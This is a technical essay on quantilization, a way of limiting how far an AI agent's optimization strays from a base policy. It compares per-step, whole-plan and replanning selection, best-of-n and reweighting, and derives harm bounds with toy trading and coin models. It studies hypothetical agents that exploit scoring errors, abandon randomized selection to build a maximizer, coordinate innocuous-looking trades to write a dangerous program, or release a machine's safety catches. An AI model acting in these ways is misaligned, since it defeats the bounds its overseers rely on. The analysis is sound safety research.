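Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that success conditioning, which means imitating the actions in successful runs, can't make performance worse. This is consistent with the previous result because Russo measures performance by the rate of success. If success means gaining $20, the base distribution succeeds one time in ten and the agent that always buys a ticket succeeds one time in five, so the success rate doubles, but so does the average loss. Russo notes more generally that defining success by a return threshold can amplify improvement but introduce misalignment with the true objective.

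### When both methods make the same selection

Per-step and whole-plan quantilization are the same rule if there is only one step. They are also the same if only one step leaves a real choice, as long as the agent faces this choice in the same situation on every run and ranks its actions by the expected utility of the whole run.

The proviso about the situation matters because the two methods can differ even when the agent makes only one choice per run. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 after a coin flip, and its utility is that number. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. An agent that selects after seeing the coin always picks a number above 0.875. An agent that selects a whole policy ranks pairs of numbers, one for heads and one for tails, and keeps those that sum to at least 1.5. It can therefore pick 0.6 after heads if its number for tails is at least 0.9.

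With several real choices, a step-by-step rule can still give exactly the same results as whole-plan quantilization. At each step, the agent draws its action from the base distribution conditioned on the finished plan being in the top fraction.

To derive the rule, let G be the set of plans in the top fraction, and suppose that the cutoff doesn't split a tie, so that G has base probability q. Let g(a_1 … a_t) be the base probability that the finished plan is in G, given the actions so far. Before the first action, g is q. After the last, it is 1 if the plan is in G and 0 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned probability of the next action is

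Q(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1)) = B(a_t | a_1 … a_(t−1)) · g(a_1 … a_t) / g(a_1 … a_(t−1)).

An action becomes more likely if it improves the prospects of finishing in the top fraction, and less likely if it harms them. For a plan in G, the probability ratios multiply to

[g(a_1) / q] · [g(a_1 a_2) / g(a_1)] · … · [1 / g(a_1 … a_(T−1))] = 1/q.

Each intermediate g appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these terms cancel and the product is 1/q for any number of steps, the same as when the agent draws the whole plan at once. If the cutoff splits a tie, g becomes the expected share of the finished plan that the quantilizer keeps, and the tied plans have a ratio below 1/q.

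Text generation is a familiar example of conditioning step by step. Carey suggests modeling a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the given prompt. The prompt restricts the base distribution to texts that start with it, and the model then samples each later token from the conditioned distribution. No text becomes more than 1/q times as likely, however long it is. But Carey adds that the guarantees are very weak because q is so low. For example, a prompt of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a q of 10^(−20).

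### The conditioned rule in the two-number game

In Taylor's game, whole-plan quantilization with q = 1/8 keeps the pairs (x, y) that sum to at least 1.5. Once the first number is x, the second must be at least 1.5 − x, which happens with base probability x − 0.5. This is g(x). The first number therefore has density

g(x) / q = 8(x − 0.5), for x between 0.5 and 1.

The second number is uniform between 1.5 − x and 1. That interval has length x − 0.5, so the density there is 1/(x − 0.5). The base density of each number is 1, which means that these densities are also the probability ratios, and they multiply to 8:

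| First number x | Ratio at the first step | Fraction kept at the second step | Ratio at the second step | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 8 |

The fraction kept at the second step depends on the first draw. After a poor first number such as 0.6, the agent must be very selective, and after a perfect one it can accept anything in the top half. The ratio at the second step grows without limit as the first number, x, approaches 0.5. But first numbers close to 0.5 are correspondingly rare, so the product of the two steps' ratios stays at 8.

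An agent that takes a fixed fraction at every step follows a different rule, because it draws the second number from the same interval whatever the first one was. Varying the fraction doesn't fix this, because the conditioned rule's first step gives numbers above 0.5 a weight that rises steadily with x, rather than drawing evenly from the numbers above a cutoff. Only the last step of the conditioned rule is an ordinary quantilization, and its fraction depends on the earlier steps.

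The same method works for policies if g averages over all the table entries that the agent hasn't drawn yet, including entries for events that never happen. In the coin example, the agent's number after heads has density 8(x − 0.5), as in the two-number game, because its unused number for tails still counts toward the policy's rank. This density is at most 4, so the cost bound is 4 for harms that depend only on the coin and the chosen number. The factor of 8 applies to harms that depend on both table entries. Such harms could occur if a rival reads the agent's program and reacts to what it would have done.

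### How chance breaks the conditioned rule

The cancellation works for plans and policies because membership in the top fraction depends only on the agent's choices. If the agent ranks trajectories instead, membership also depends on luck, and the cost bound can fail.

Suppose a fund has a profit target for the week. A human trader makes a bold trade on Monday with probability 0.16, and the market then rises or falls with equal probability. Without the bold trade, the fund can't meet its target. With it, the fund meets the target if the market rises, but after a fall it does so only if the trader makes a huge bet on Tuesday, which happens one time in four. The trader meets the target with probability 0.16 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.1, so the runs that meet it are the top tenth.

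An agent that draws each action from the runs that met the target always makes the bold trade, and always makes the huge bet after a fall. So in half of its runs, it makes the bold trade, the market falls, and it makes the huge bet. The human does this in one run out of fifty. The agent therefore does it 25 times as often as the human, although 1/q is 10.

The calculation leaves out the market, which fell in only 20% of the human's successful runs, compared with 50% in general, a ratio of 0.4. Conditioning the whole trajectory would multiply this by 6.25 for the bold trade and 4 for the bet, which gives 10. The agent can apply the ratios for the trade and the bet but can't make the market fall less often, so it ends up with 6.25 × 4 = 25.

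The result can even be worse than the bound for per-step quantilization. If the human in the example instead makes the bold trade one time in five and the huge bet only one time in a million, the target runs are still about a tenth of the total. The agent still makes the huge bet after every fall, so the sequence of bold trade, fall and huge bet becomes five million times as likely. Two separate selections at q = 0.1 could make it at most 100 times as likely. No bound that depends only on q and T limits this factor, because bad luck can reduce the chance of success to almost nothing, and the agent then takes whatever rare action restores it.

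*Scalable Soft Optimization* acknowledges part of this problem. It states that when the dynamics are stochastic, the agent's runs usually won't follow the intended distribution, and that the agent may seek or avoid risk depending on the situation.

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained by conditioning reaches its target reliably if and only if knowing that a run reached the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded. Under this condition, every ratio for the environment equals 1, so the 1/q bound holds again.

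Russo describes success conditioning as conservative. The paper proves that it solves an optimization problem with a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the squared probability ratio under the old policy, minus 1. But the data determine that limit, and the paper shows that the divergence at each state equals the relative improvement in the success rate there. In the modified fund example, after a fall, the huge bet raises the chance of success from one in a million to certainty, so the divergence there is about a million. The method changes a policy gently only where success was already fairly common or where actions have little influence on it.

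Repeating the procedure removes the bound even when a single round stays within it. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between a common action that succeeds half the time and a rare one, taken one time in a thousand, that succeeds 60% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of the rare action by 1.2. The agent takes it about one time in 830 after one round, and half the time after 38 rounds.

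### Why exponential reweighting splits more easily

Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution leads to exponential reweighting, and a theorem in *BayesFlow* (2026) shows that this holds for whole sequences too. With optimization pressure β, a run with total reward R has probability

P(τ) = B(τ) · e^(βR) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

This distribution also has an exact step-by-step form. Assume for now that the environment is deterministic. Define the look-ahead value V(h) as the logarithm of the base distribution's average of e^(β × reward still to come), given the history h. If action a earns reward r and leads to history h′, the agent takes it with probability

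Q(a | h) = B(a | h) · e^(βr + V(h′) − V(h)).

When we multiply the factors for each step over a run, the look-ahead values cancel as g did. This leaves e^(βR)/Z, because V is log Z at the start and 0 at the end.

So both rules can run one step at a time and both require the agent to look ahead, but they differ in how they treat the past. *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (2026) uses the exponential of summed rewards as the likelihood that a run is "optimal". The exponential of a sum is a product with one factor per step. The factors for rewards already earned are the same for every available action, so they cancel, and the agent needs to know only its current state and what may follow. The divergence for a whole run is likewise the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a designer can apply the same penalty rate at every step.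 In the two-number game, the agent weights each number by e^(β × number) and ignores the first when it draws the second.

A hard cutoff on the total can't be split into a separate condition for each step. For example, whether y satisfies x + y ≥ 1.5 depends on x. The agent therefore has to keep a tally, which a constant q at each step ignores. *Scalable Soft Optimization* deals with this by storing the sum of past rewards in the state and giving it as the reward at the last step. The same issue arises in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026), because the best action depends on the history whenever the objective depends on quantiles of the total return. Its learned model of future returns takes the reward collected so far as an input.

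Exponential reweighting can be applied step by step, but that doesn't make it safer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of T steps, a trajectory can become up to e^(βT) times as likely, which is about 22,000 for β = 1 and T = 10. A designer has to reduce β in proportion to 1/T to keep this limit constant as runs get longer, while a top-fraction cut over whole plans keeps its limit constant without adjustment.

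The two rules nearly agree when the reward is 0 for success and −1 for failure, a case that *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) considers. When β is large, the exponential weights almost rule out failed runs, so the best policy under the KL penalty approximates the base distribution conditioned on success. If success means finishing in the top tenth, that conditioned distribution is a 0.1-quantilizer over whole runs. At β = 10, a failed run has e^(−10), or 0.000045, times the weight of a successful one, and only 0.04% of the agent's runs fall outside the top tenth. A developer could therefore approximate whole-plan quantilization with standard training methods, at least where the environment adds no randomness of its own, as when a model writes a single answer.

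*Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests replacing the cutoff with a smooth, S-shaped curve whose width α the developer can gradually reduce. In practice, the developer caps the return near the threshold and then applies the usual exponential method. A run's weight increases as its return rises toward the threshold, but barely increases beyond it.

Random outcomes also cause problems for the exponential rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that exact inference in this kind of model produces risk-seeking policies when the dynamics are random, and calls this optimism an artifact. In the lottery, with β = 0.2 per dollar, buying a ticket has weight 0.2·e^4 + 0.8·e^(−2), or about 11, and keeping the money has weight 1, so the agent buys a ticket 92% of the time. The standard correction takes the environment's probabilities as fixed and averages the value over outcomes before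 exponentiating. Buying then has weight e^(0.2 × (−4)), or about 0.45, and the agent buys 31% of the time.

Kolb expects a quantilizer built on the same algorithm to inherit this correction, but writes that further adjustments would be ideal. A good reason to want them is that, with the correction, sharpening the curve produces a maximizer of the capped return instead of recovering the quantilizer as intended. When the width α is small, a run that misses the threshold by s dollars has a log-likelihood of about −s/α. The corrected agent averages this log-likelihood, so it weights each action by exp(−expected shortfall/α). Suppose no action is sure to reach the threshold, and a one-in-a-million action has an expected shortfall $1 smaller than any other. At α = $0.05, its relative weight grows by a factor of e^20, about 500 million, and the agent takes it more than 99% of the time.

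### Whether the agent keeps sampling

An agent that chooses one step at a time could abandon the quantilizing rule partway through, for example by building a maximizer. If it judges options only by the utility function used to rank them, it has a reason to do so, because a random mixture of options never scores higher than the best option in the mixture.

One response is to change what the agent is trying to achieve. An *infrafunction* represents a goal as a set of utility functions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. Suppose the set contains every utility V whose average distance from the ranking utility U, under the base distribution, is at most ε. The worst V puts the whole discrepancy on the options whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the base distribution. The agent's guarantee is then its expected ranking utility minus ε times its largest probability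 ratio. This is the same trade-off as E_Q[U] − k/q, with ε in place of k. A quantilizer achieves the best guarantee, so an agent with this goal gains nothing by giving up randomization.

A more direct argument assumes only that the true utility is within ε of the ranking utility U on average under the base distribution. Any policy that builds a maximizer, and so makes the true utility fall short of U by L, then has base probability at most ε/L. A quantilizer that draws one policy at the start chooses such a policy with probability at most ε/(qL). Because the ratios telescope, the same bound holds for plans and policies when the agent samples one action at a time from the quantilizer's distribution over the whole run, conditional on its earlier actions. With ε = 0.001 and L = 100, the base distribution builds the harmful maximizer at most one time in 100,000, and a 0.1-quantilizer at most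 one time in 10,000. With a fixed q of 0.1 at every step, the bound would reach 1 after five steps and no longer guarantee anything.

The assumption is the main difficulty. If the base distribution is spread over simple programs, "create an optimizer" may be a common way to score well, and policies that do this could make up most of the top fraction. A base distribution of human behavior through a narrow interface would contain fewer of them, though people do write programs that act on their behalf. The assumption is also hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that a base policy causes a harm less than once in 100,000 runs, a designer needs about 300,000 runs in which the harm never occurs, and any of those runs could cause it.

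## What each method gains in utility and what it costs to run

Suppose an agent makes 100 independent trades in a year and can score each one exactly before making it. Under the base distribution, the ranking utility of each trade is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The year's utility is the sum over the trades, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √100 = 10. Real tasks are rarely this simple, but the model allows an exact comparison of the two methods.

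The average of the top fraction q of a standard normal distribution is

m(q) = φ(z)/q,

where z is the cutoff that a draw exceeds with probability q, and φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). For q = 0.1, z is 1.28 and the average is 1.755.

### Four agents with 100 choices each

A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws one of the plans whose total is above 12.8. Its expected gain over the base distribution is 10 × 1.755, or about 17.5, and its cost bound is 10.

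A per-step quantilizer held to the same total bound must use q = 0.977 for each trade. It discards only trades more than two standard deviations below the mean, which raises the average trade by 0.055 and the year's total by 5.5.

A per-step quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains 1.755 on each trade, or about 175 over the year. Its cost bound is 10^100.

The fourth agent replans before each trade. It draws a plan for all the remaining trades from the top tenth of such plans, makes the first trade and discards the rest. When n trades remain, their total has standard deviation √n, so the plan it draws has an average total of 1.755·√n. Each trade contributes an equal part of this on average, so the first one adds 1.755/√n. Summing from n = 100 down to n = 1 gives 1.755 × 18.59, or about 33.

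| Agent | Expected gain | Cost bound | Typical probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step, q = 0.977 | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.1 | 17.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Replanning, q = 0.1 | 33 | 10^100 | about 7,000 |
| Per-step, q = 0.1 | 175 | 10^100 | 10^100 |

The last column gives the geometric mean of the probability ratio over the agent's runs. Each of the three agents that don't replan has the same ratio on every run. The replanning agent's ratio varies from run to run, and the worst case is very far from the typical one.

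### Why replanning loses the guarantee

The replanning agent stays close to the base distribution at first. With 100 trades left, one good trade has little effect on whether the whole plan is in the top tenth, so a trade with utility 2 is only 1.4 times as likely as under the base distribution. This factor rises to 2.5 with ten trades left and to 10 at the last trade. The last ten trades contribute about 8.8 of the total gain of 33.

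No step's ratio can exceed 10, but in principle every step's ratio can come arbitrarily close to 10. On the first trade, a ratio of 9 would require a utility of more than 25, which a standard normal distribution almost never produces. Other distributions make high ratios easy to reach. Suppose each trade includes an option that has base probability 0.001 and an enormous score, perhaps because it exploits an error in how the fund books profits. Suppose the market also crashes if the trader uses that option at least three times in a year.

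Under the base distribution, a market crash happens in about one year in 6,600. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes a crash ten times as likely, or one year in 660. The replanning agent uses the exploit on 1% of its trades instead of 0.1%, because any plan that starts with the exploit is in the top tenth. It therefore crashes the market in about 8% of years, roughly 530 times the base rate.

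The two agents differ after the first exploit. The year's total is then already in the top tenth, so if the agent drew one plan for the whole year, its later trades follow the base distribution. The replanning agent ignores the score it has already earned, ranks the plans for the rest of the year, and again draws from the top tenth.

In the conditioned rule for sampling one step at a time, each step's ratio has a denominator that cancels the numerator before it. Replanning replaces all of these denominators with q, so a run's ratio is

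[g_1/q] · [g_2/q] · … · [g_T/q],

where g_t is now the chance that a plan starting with the chosen action falls in the top tenth of plans for the steps that remain. Nothing cancels, and each g_t can be close to 1.

Taylor's two-number game shows the same effect on a smaller scale. With q = 1/8, drawing the pair once gives a cost bound of 8 and an average sum of 1.67. Drawing a pair, keeping its first number and then selecting a new second number from the top eighth gives a bound of 32 and an average sum of 1.77. Selecting each number separately gives a bound of 64 and an average sum of 1.875.

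An agent can redraw its plan any number of times if it keeps the original cutoff. In the 100-trade model, the total for the whole year, including what the agent has already earned, must be above 12.8. Halfway through the year, an agent with a total of 0 would draw from the top 3.5% of the remaining plans. With a total of 10, it would draw from the top 35%, and with 15, from the top 62%. This is conditional sampling, so the gain is still 17.5 and the bound is still 10.

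Replanning can loosen the cost bound even though it looks harmless. Engineers often have a controller recompute its plan at every step, because the old plan may no longer suit the situation. If the agent has drawn only a list of actions and selects again whenever it observes something new, each new selection multiplies the bound by up to 1/q. Drawing a complete policy avoids this, because the policy already specifies how to respond to new observations.

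### How the gains grow with the horizon

The four agents are identical when there is only one trade, and they separate quickly after that:

| Agent | T = 1 | T = 100 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step, total bound 10 | 1.755 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| Whole-plan, q = 0.1 | 1.755 | 17.5 | 175 |
| Replanning, q = 0.1 | 1.755 | 33 | 348 |
| Per-step, q = 0.1 | 1.755 | 175 | 17,550 |

Quantilizing whole plans gains 1.755·√T, where T is the number of trades. Good and bad trades partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows with √T, and the average of the top tenth stays a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. Quantilizing each trade at a fixed q improves every trade by 1.755 on average, so the gain grows in proportion to T.

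The replanning agent's gain also grows with the square root of the number of steps, T, and approaches twice the whole-plan gain on long runs. An agent that selects at each step under a fixed total bound hardly benefits from a longer horizon, because the share of actions it can discard at each step shrinks roughly as 1/T.

The average gain per step from quantilizing whole plans shrinks as the run gets longer, from 0.175 per trade over 100 trades to 0.0175 over 10,000. On a very long task, a whole-plan quantilizer therefore behaves much like the base distribution at most steps. This keeps its cost bound at 10, but it also means the agent gains much less utility than one that selects at every step.

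The spread of totals grows as √T when the steps are independent. If one early decision determines most of the year's result, the spread grows faster than √T, and a single draw of a whole plan gains correspondingly more. At the extreme, if 100 trades all succeed or fail together, their total has a standard deviation of 100, and drawing from the top tenth of plans gains 175 with a cost bound of 10.

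### Why one whole-plan draw wins at an equal bound

The whole-plan quantilizer gained more than three times as much as the per-step agent with the same bound of 10. It can never gain less in a setting like this one, where the plan determines the utility. If a per-step agent has cost bound F, it makes no complete plan more than F times as likely as the base distribution does. A whole-plan quantilizer with q = 1/F gets the highest expected utility of any distribution within that limit, including the per-step agent's.

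The post *when to use quantilization* points out that quantilizing with different limits on the probability ratio gives the whole frontier between expected utility and guaranteed protection. A per-step agent can at best reach that frontier, and usually falls below it.

The gap is narrower when selection is strong. At a bound of 10^100, a whole-plan quantilizer gains about 213, compared with 175 for the per-step agent. The whole-plan quantilizer can gain 175 with a bound of about 10^68, which is smaller by a factor of 10^32 but still useless as a guarantee.

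When chance events come between the choices, the two methods have to be compared over the same kind of option. In the earlier example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 after a coin flip, and the number is its utility. If it selects from the top eighth after seeing the coin, it averages 0.9375, and no combination of coin and number becomes more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution. A quantilizer over whole policies, each with one number for heads and one for tails, meets the same limit on observed runs with q = 1/32 but averages only 0.917.

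This doesn't contradict the theorem. Treated as a distribution over policies, the agent that selects after the flip has a largest ratio of 64, because it is selective about both numbers, including the one it never uses. A whole-policy draw with q = 1/64 averages 0.941, slightly more than that agent does. Protecting against harms that depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances uses up some of the bound. If the designers are sure that only actual events can cause harm, they can do better by having the agent select after the flip.

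### Best-of-n as an approximate quantilizer

A designer can rarely list and sort every plan, but can often draw plans from the base distribution and score them. Given the cutoff score for the top fraction q, the agent can draw plans until one reaches it, which takes 1/q draws on average and gives an exact quantilizer. Without the cutoff, the usual substitute is best-of-n sampling.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out a simple case in which outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and higher ones score better. Best-of-n then makes an output at position u more likely by a factor of

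n · u^(n−1).

The same formula holds for any continuous distribution of scores if u is the share of the base distribution that scores lower. Its maximum is n, reached at the highest score, so best-of-10 has the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

A quantilizer's ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q at the cutoff, while best-of-n's rises smoothly. With n = 10, the ratio is 0.02 at the median, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top. All ten candidates fall outside the top tenth 35% of the time (0.9^10), and then the chosen output does too. Best-of-10 therefore gains 1.54 on a single trade, compared with 1.755 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and 15.4 compared with 17.5 when choosing among whole plans.

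The agent can close most of this gap by drawing more candidates without becoming more selective. If it draws 100 and picks at random among the best ten, no option becomes more than ten times as likely, and the gain on a single trade rises to about 1.73. If it takes the single best of the 100, the gain rises to about 2.5, but an option can become up to 100 times as likely.

That distinction matters when developers have computing power to spare. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a method's computation by the number of samples it draws from the original model. They prove that best-of-N, with N properly tuned, is optimal when judged by how often its outputs beat the original model's in pairwise comparisons. The proof assumes that the learned score mostly agrees with the true one when comparing two typical outputs.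 With a large N, the method can still pick outputs that exploit errors in the score. They therefore propose a variant whose performance provably doesn't decay as N grows. The variant penalizes a divergence that is zero whenever no output becomes more than M times as likely as under the original model, so it too controls the probability ratio separately from the number of samples.

### Why searching over long plans is so expensive

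If an agent uses best-of-n at each of T steps, its cost bound is n^T. With ten candidates for each of the 100 trades, it scores 1,000 trades and gains about 154. The best of ten complete plans gains only 15.4, although those plans also contain 1,000 trades.

The tenfold difference comes from combining choices across steps. An agent that picks the best of ten candidates at each of 100 steps in effect chooses the best of 10^100 plans, while scoring only 1,000 trades. Beirami and colleagues describe the same effect in text generation. Selecting text block by block in effect scores a number of complete outputs that grows exponentially with the number of blocks, while their upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence grows only linearly.

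Without recombination, sampling whole plans cannot practically achieve the same gain. An exact per-step quantilizer that knows the cutoff for each trade also scores about 1,000 trades on average and gains 175. To gain 175, a whole-plan quantilizer needs q of about 8 × 10^(−69), so it would have to draw about 10^68 complete plans before one passed. Even the smaller gain of 154 would require choosing the best of about 6 × 10^52 plans.

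Quantilizing blocks of actions falls between quantilizing each action and quantilizing the whole plan. In the table below, the agent divides the year into equal blocks and draws each block's trades from the top tenth of candidates for that block. It scores about 1,000 trades in every row.

| Blocks | Gain | Cost bound | Gain of one whole-year draw with the same bound | Whole-year plans that draw needs |
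|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 35 | 10^4 | 40 | 10^4 |
| 10 | 55 | 10^10 | 65 | 10^10 |
| 25 | 88 | 10^25 | 105 | 10^25 |
| 100 | 175 | 10^100 | 213 | 10^100 |

For the same cost bound, quantilizing the whole year's plan always gains at least as much utility as selecting in smaller parts, but with simple sampling it takes too much computation to be practical after the first few rows of the table. Making four quarterly selections instead gains about a ninth less and needs a thousandth as much computation.

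The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing takes too much computation for the advantage it brings. Whether this is true depends on q. A single draw from the top tenth takes ten samples, however long the plan is. Stronger selection soon adds little utility relative to the extra computation. Going from q = 0.1 to q = 10^(−6) takes 100,000 times as many samples and raises the gain in the trading model from 17.5 to 49.

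*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun et al., 2025) proves that this growth in compute is not limited to normal distributions. It considers a sequence of m independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, where the sequence's reward is the average. Blockwise sampling draws n whole sequences and keeps the best, while symbolwise sampling draws n candidates for each symbol.

The average reward of a long sequence tends to be close to the mean reward μ. The chance that the average over a sequence of length m beats μ by at least ε is at most e^(−2mε²), so the number of sequences blockwise sampling needs grows exponentially with m. In symbolwise sampling, if each reward is 0 or 1, the best of n candidates for a symbol has reward 1 with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^n, so the n needed for a given gain doesn't depend on the length.

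For example, suppose there are 100 symbols with a mean reward of 0.5 and a target of 0.8. Three candidates per symbol, or 300 in total, give an expected reward of 0.875. Reaching the target by selecting among whole sequences takes about 66 million candidates according to the formula, and about two billion according to an exact calculation with the binomial distribution. Tests on language models also show a saving from selecting in smaller pieces, but a much smaller one. Beirami and colleagues mention that block-by-block selection needs a tenth as many candidates, which matches the experiments of Mudgal and colleagues (2023) in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

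Verdun and colleagues also show that the penalty comes from selecting among samples, not from working with whole sequences. If the designer can compute the exponentially reweighted distribution exactly, reweighting each symbol gives the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence as reweighting the whole sequence. Their "soft" version of best-of-n picks one of the n candidates with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Its error in approximating the exact distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the number of samples needed for a given error again grows exponentially with the block length.

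In the trading model, exact reweighting moves each trade's distribution upward by a fixed amount. A shift of 0.175 per trade gains the same 17.5 as the whole-plan quantilizer, with a lower KL divergence (1.54 instead of 2.30). But the probability ratio has no upper limit, so the method has no finite cost bound.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove a related result for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They compare best-of-n over whole sequences with the policy that gains the most reward for a given KL divergence per symbol, δ. If n = e^(mδ), where m is the number of symbols, the per-symbol difference between the two approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. Whole-sequence sampling can therefore come close to the best available trade-off, but for 1,000 symbols and δ = 0.1 it needs e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, samples.

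Step-by-step selection has its own drawbacks. Verdun and colleagues note that scoring every symbol can take too much computation to be practical when the reward model is slow. The agent also needs a meaningful score for unfinished work. In the trading model each trade has its own utility, but a half-written proof or a half-finished negotiation may have no obvious score until it is complete. Beirami and colleagues explain that in text generation, the score for a partial output should estimate how good the finished output will be.

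An agent that can make such estimates can also avoid blind sampling of whole plans. With the original cutoff c and a total of s so far, the chance that a plan with n trades left ends in the top fraction is Φ((s − c)/√n), where Φ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below the given value. The agent can use this chance to weight its candidates for each trade, and so build a plan with the same distribution as one drawn by quantilizing whole plans. The figure of 10^68 therefore applies to finding a very good plan without any forecast along the way. Where forecasts are poor, the agent must either do that blind search, accept a smaller gain, or select afresh at each step and accept the weaker bound.

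## When costs add up across steps: from independent games to Markov decision processes

The bound q^(−T) is weak because it has to cover harms that need a particular action at every step. Many harms simply add up across steps. If each bad trade hurts one customer, the harm for the year is the sum of the harms from the separate trades, and drawing every trade from the top tenth makes the expected sum at most ten times as large. In the model with 100 trades, an agent that selects this way still gains 175, but its cost bound falls from 10^100 to 10. The improvement depends on the harms being separate and on no trade changing the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

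### Independent games

Taylor considers games in which the agent picks one action each, and nothing it does in one game affects another. The base distribution draws each action independently. An **additive cost** is a sum of separate costs, one for each game:

c(a_1, …, a_T) = c_1(a_1) + c_2(a_2) + … + c_T(a_T), with every c_t ≥ 0.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the proof can take the games one at a time. In each game the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and therefore

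E_Q[c] = Σ E_Q[c_t(a_t)] ≤ Σ (1/q) · E_B[c_t(a_t)] = (1/q) · E_B[c].

Taylor writes this out for two games, and the same argument works for any T. Suppose a human trader does $1,000 of damage to a customer on one trade in a thousand. Over 250 trades, the human's expected damage is $250, and the expected damage from a 0.1-quantilizer that selects each trade separately is at most $2,500.

The proof needs only a limit on each action's probability, so it also covers the agent that replans before every trade. Drawing the whole plan at once raises additive harms even less. If only trades in the top tenth do damage, selecting each trade separately multiplies the expected damage by 10, while drawing a 100-trade plan all at once multiplies it by about 1.3.

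The chance that at least one trade does damage also grows by at most a factor of 1/q, although it is not a sum over trades. With the numbers above, the chance over the year rises from 22% to at most 92%, a factor of only 4.2, because a year with several bad trades counts once.

### The share trader

Taylor also gives an example of how badly the additive assumption can fail. An agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin flip. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 in a file, then runs the file as a program after a million bits. The agent's trades could encode the source code of a dangerous AI.

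The coin would make each of those trades half the time, so the agent is at most twice as likely to make each one. But if the program fills the file, the coin writes it with probability 2^(−1,000,000), while the agent writes it every time. A designer who assumed additive costs would still conclude that the agent is at most twice as harmful as the coin.

Taylor adds that independent quantilization would not produce this outcome. An agent that ranks each minute's trade by profit leaves a record of market movements, which would match the program only by an absurd coincidence. The example is an objection to the additive cost constraint, which permits an agent to coordinate a million harmless-looking trades for a harmful purpose. Taylor asks whether some constraint on costs could allow independent quantilization, or something like it, but forbid such an agent.

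### Harms that depend on a few actions

One assumption between the two extremes is that the cost is a sum of parts, each of which is never negative and depends on at most k actions. A market crash that needs one trade on Monday and another on Tuesday has k = 2. For a part that depends on the actions in games t_1, …, t_k, independence gives

Q(a_t1) · … · Q(a_tk) ≤ q^(−k) · B(a_t1) · … · B(a_tk).

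The expected value of each part therefore grows by at most a factor of q^(−k), and so does the total, however many games the agent plays. Taylor's additive bound is the case k = 1, and the general bound is the case k = T.

The table below shows how much the assumption helps in the model with 100 trades. In every row the designers want a cost bound of 10, so they set q = 10^(−1/k) for each trade.

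| Most actions a harm can depend on (k) | Fraction q for each trade | Expected gain over 100 trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 175 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 113 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 86 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 36 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 5.5 |

Drawing a whole plan once gains 17.5 with the same bound and requires no assumption about k. So in this model, selecting each trade separately is the better choice only if the designers are confident that no harm depends on more than about 25 trades.

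The limit q^(−k) also holds for harms that occur when the agent takes a certain kind of action at least k times. The accounting exploit crashes the market after three uses, so k is 3 and the limit at q = 0.1 is 1,000. The replanning agent's factor of about 530 is below this limit.

It is easy to underestimate k, because it includes the actions that could have prevented the harm as well as those that caused it. Suppose a mistaken order does damage unless the trader cancels it within 20 days. A human who cancels it with probability 0.5 each day will leave it uncancelled about one time in a million. If cancelling always ranks below ignoring the order, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 or less never cancels. Here k is 21, because the harm depends on the order and on the action taken on each of the 20 days.

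This answers only part of Taylor's question. The assumption excludes harms like the share trader's, where k is a million, but it does not exclude the agent. With q = 0.5 and a ranking utility that happens to score "sell" higher in exactly the right minutes, independent quantilization writes the dangerous program. A constraint that allows independent quantilization for every ranking utility must therefore also allow that agent. Probability ratios alone cannot distinguish the two, so a designer has to look at how the agent ranks its actions.

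### When an action changes what comes next

In most tasks the agent's actions affect its later situation, and an additive cost no longer guarantees a small factor. The cost at step t depends on the state the agent is in, and the state may depend on every earlier action. If we add up all the ways to reach state s_t and then take action a_t, each of the t actions can contribute a factor of 1/q:

P_Q(s_t, a_t) ≤ q^(−t) · P_B(s_t, a_t).

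The expected cost at step t can therefore be q^(−t) times as large as under the base policy.

Suppose a machine has six safety catches. Each day a human operator releases the next catch with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely. The machine breaks when all six catches are off, so the operator breaks it in one run in a million. The cost is additive because it is incurred once, in a single state. But if releasing the next catch is the top-ranked action every day, a per-step 0.1-quantilizer breaks the machine in every run.

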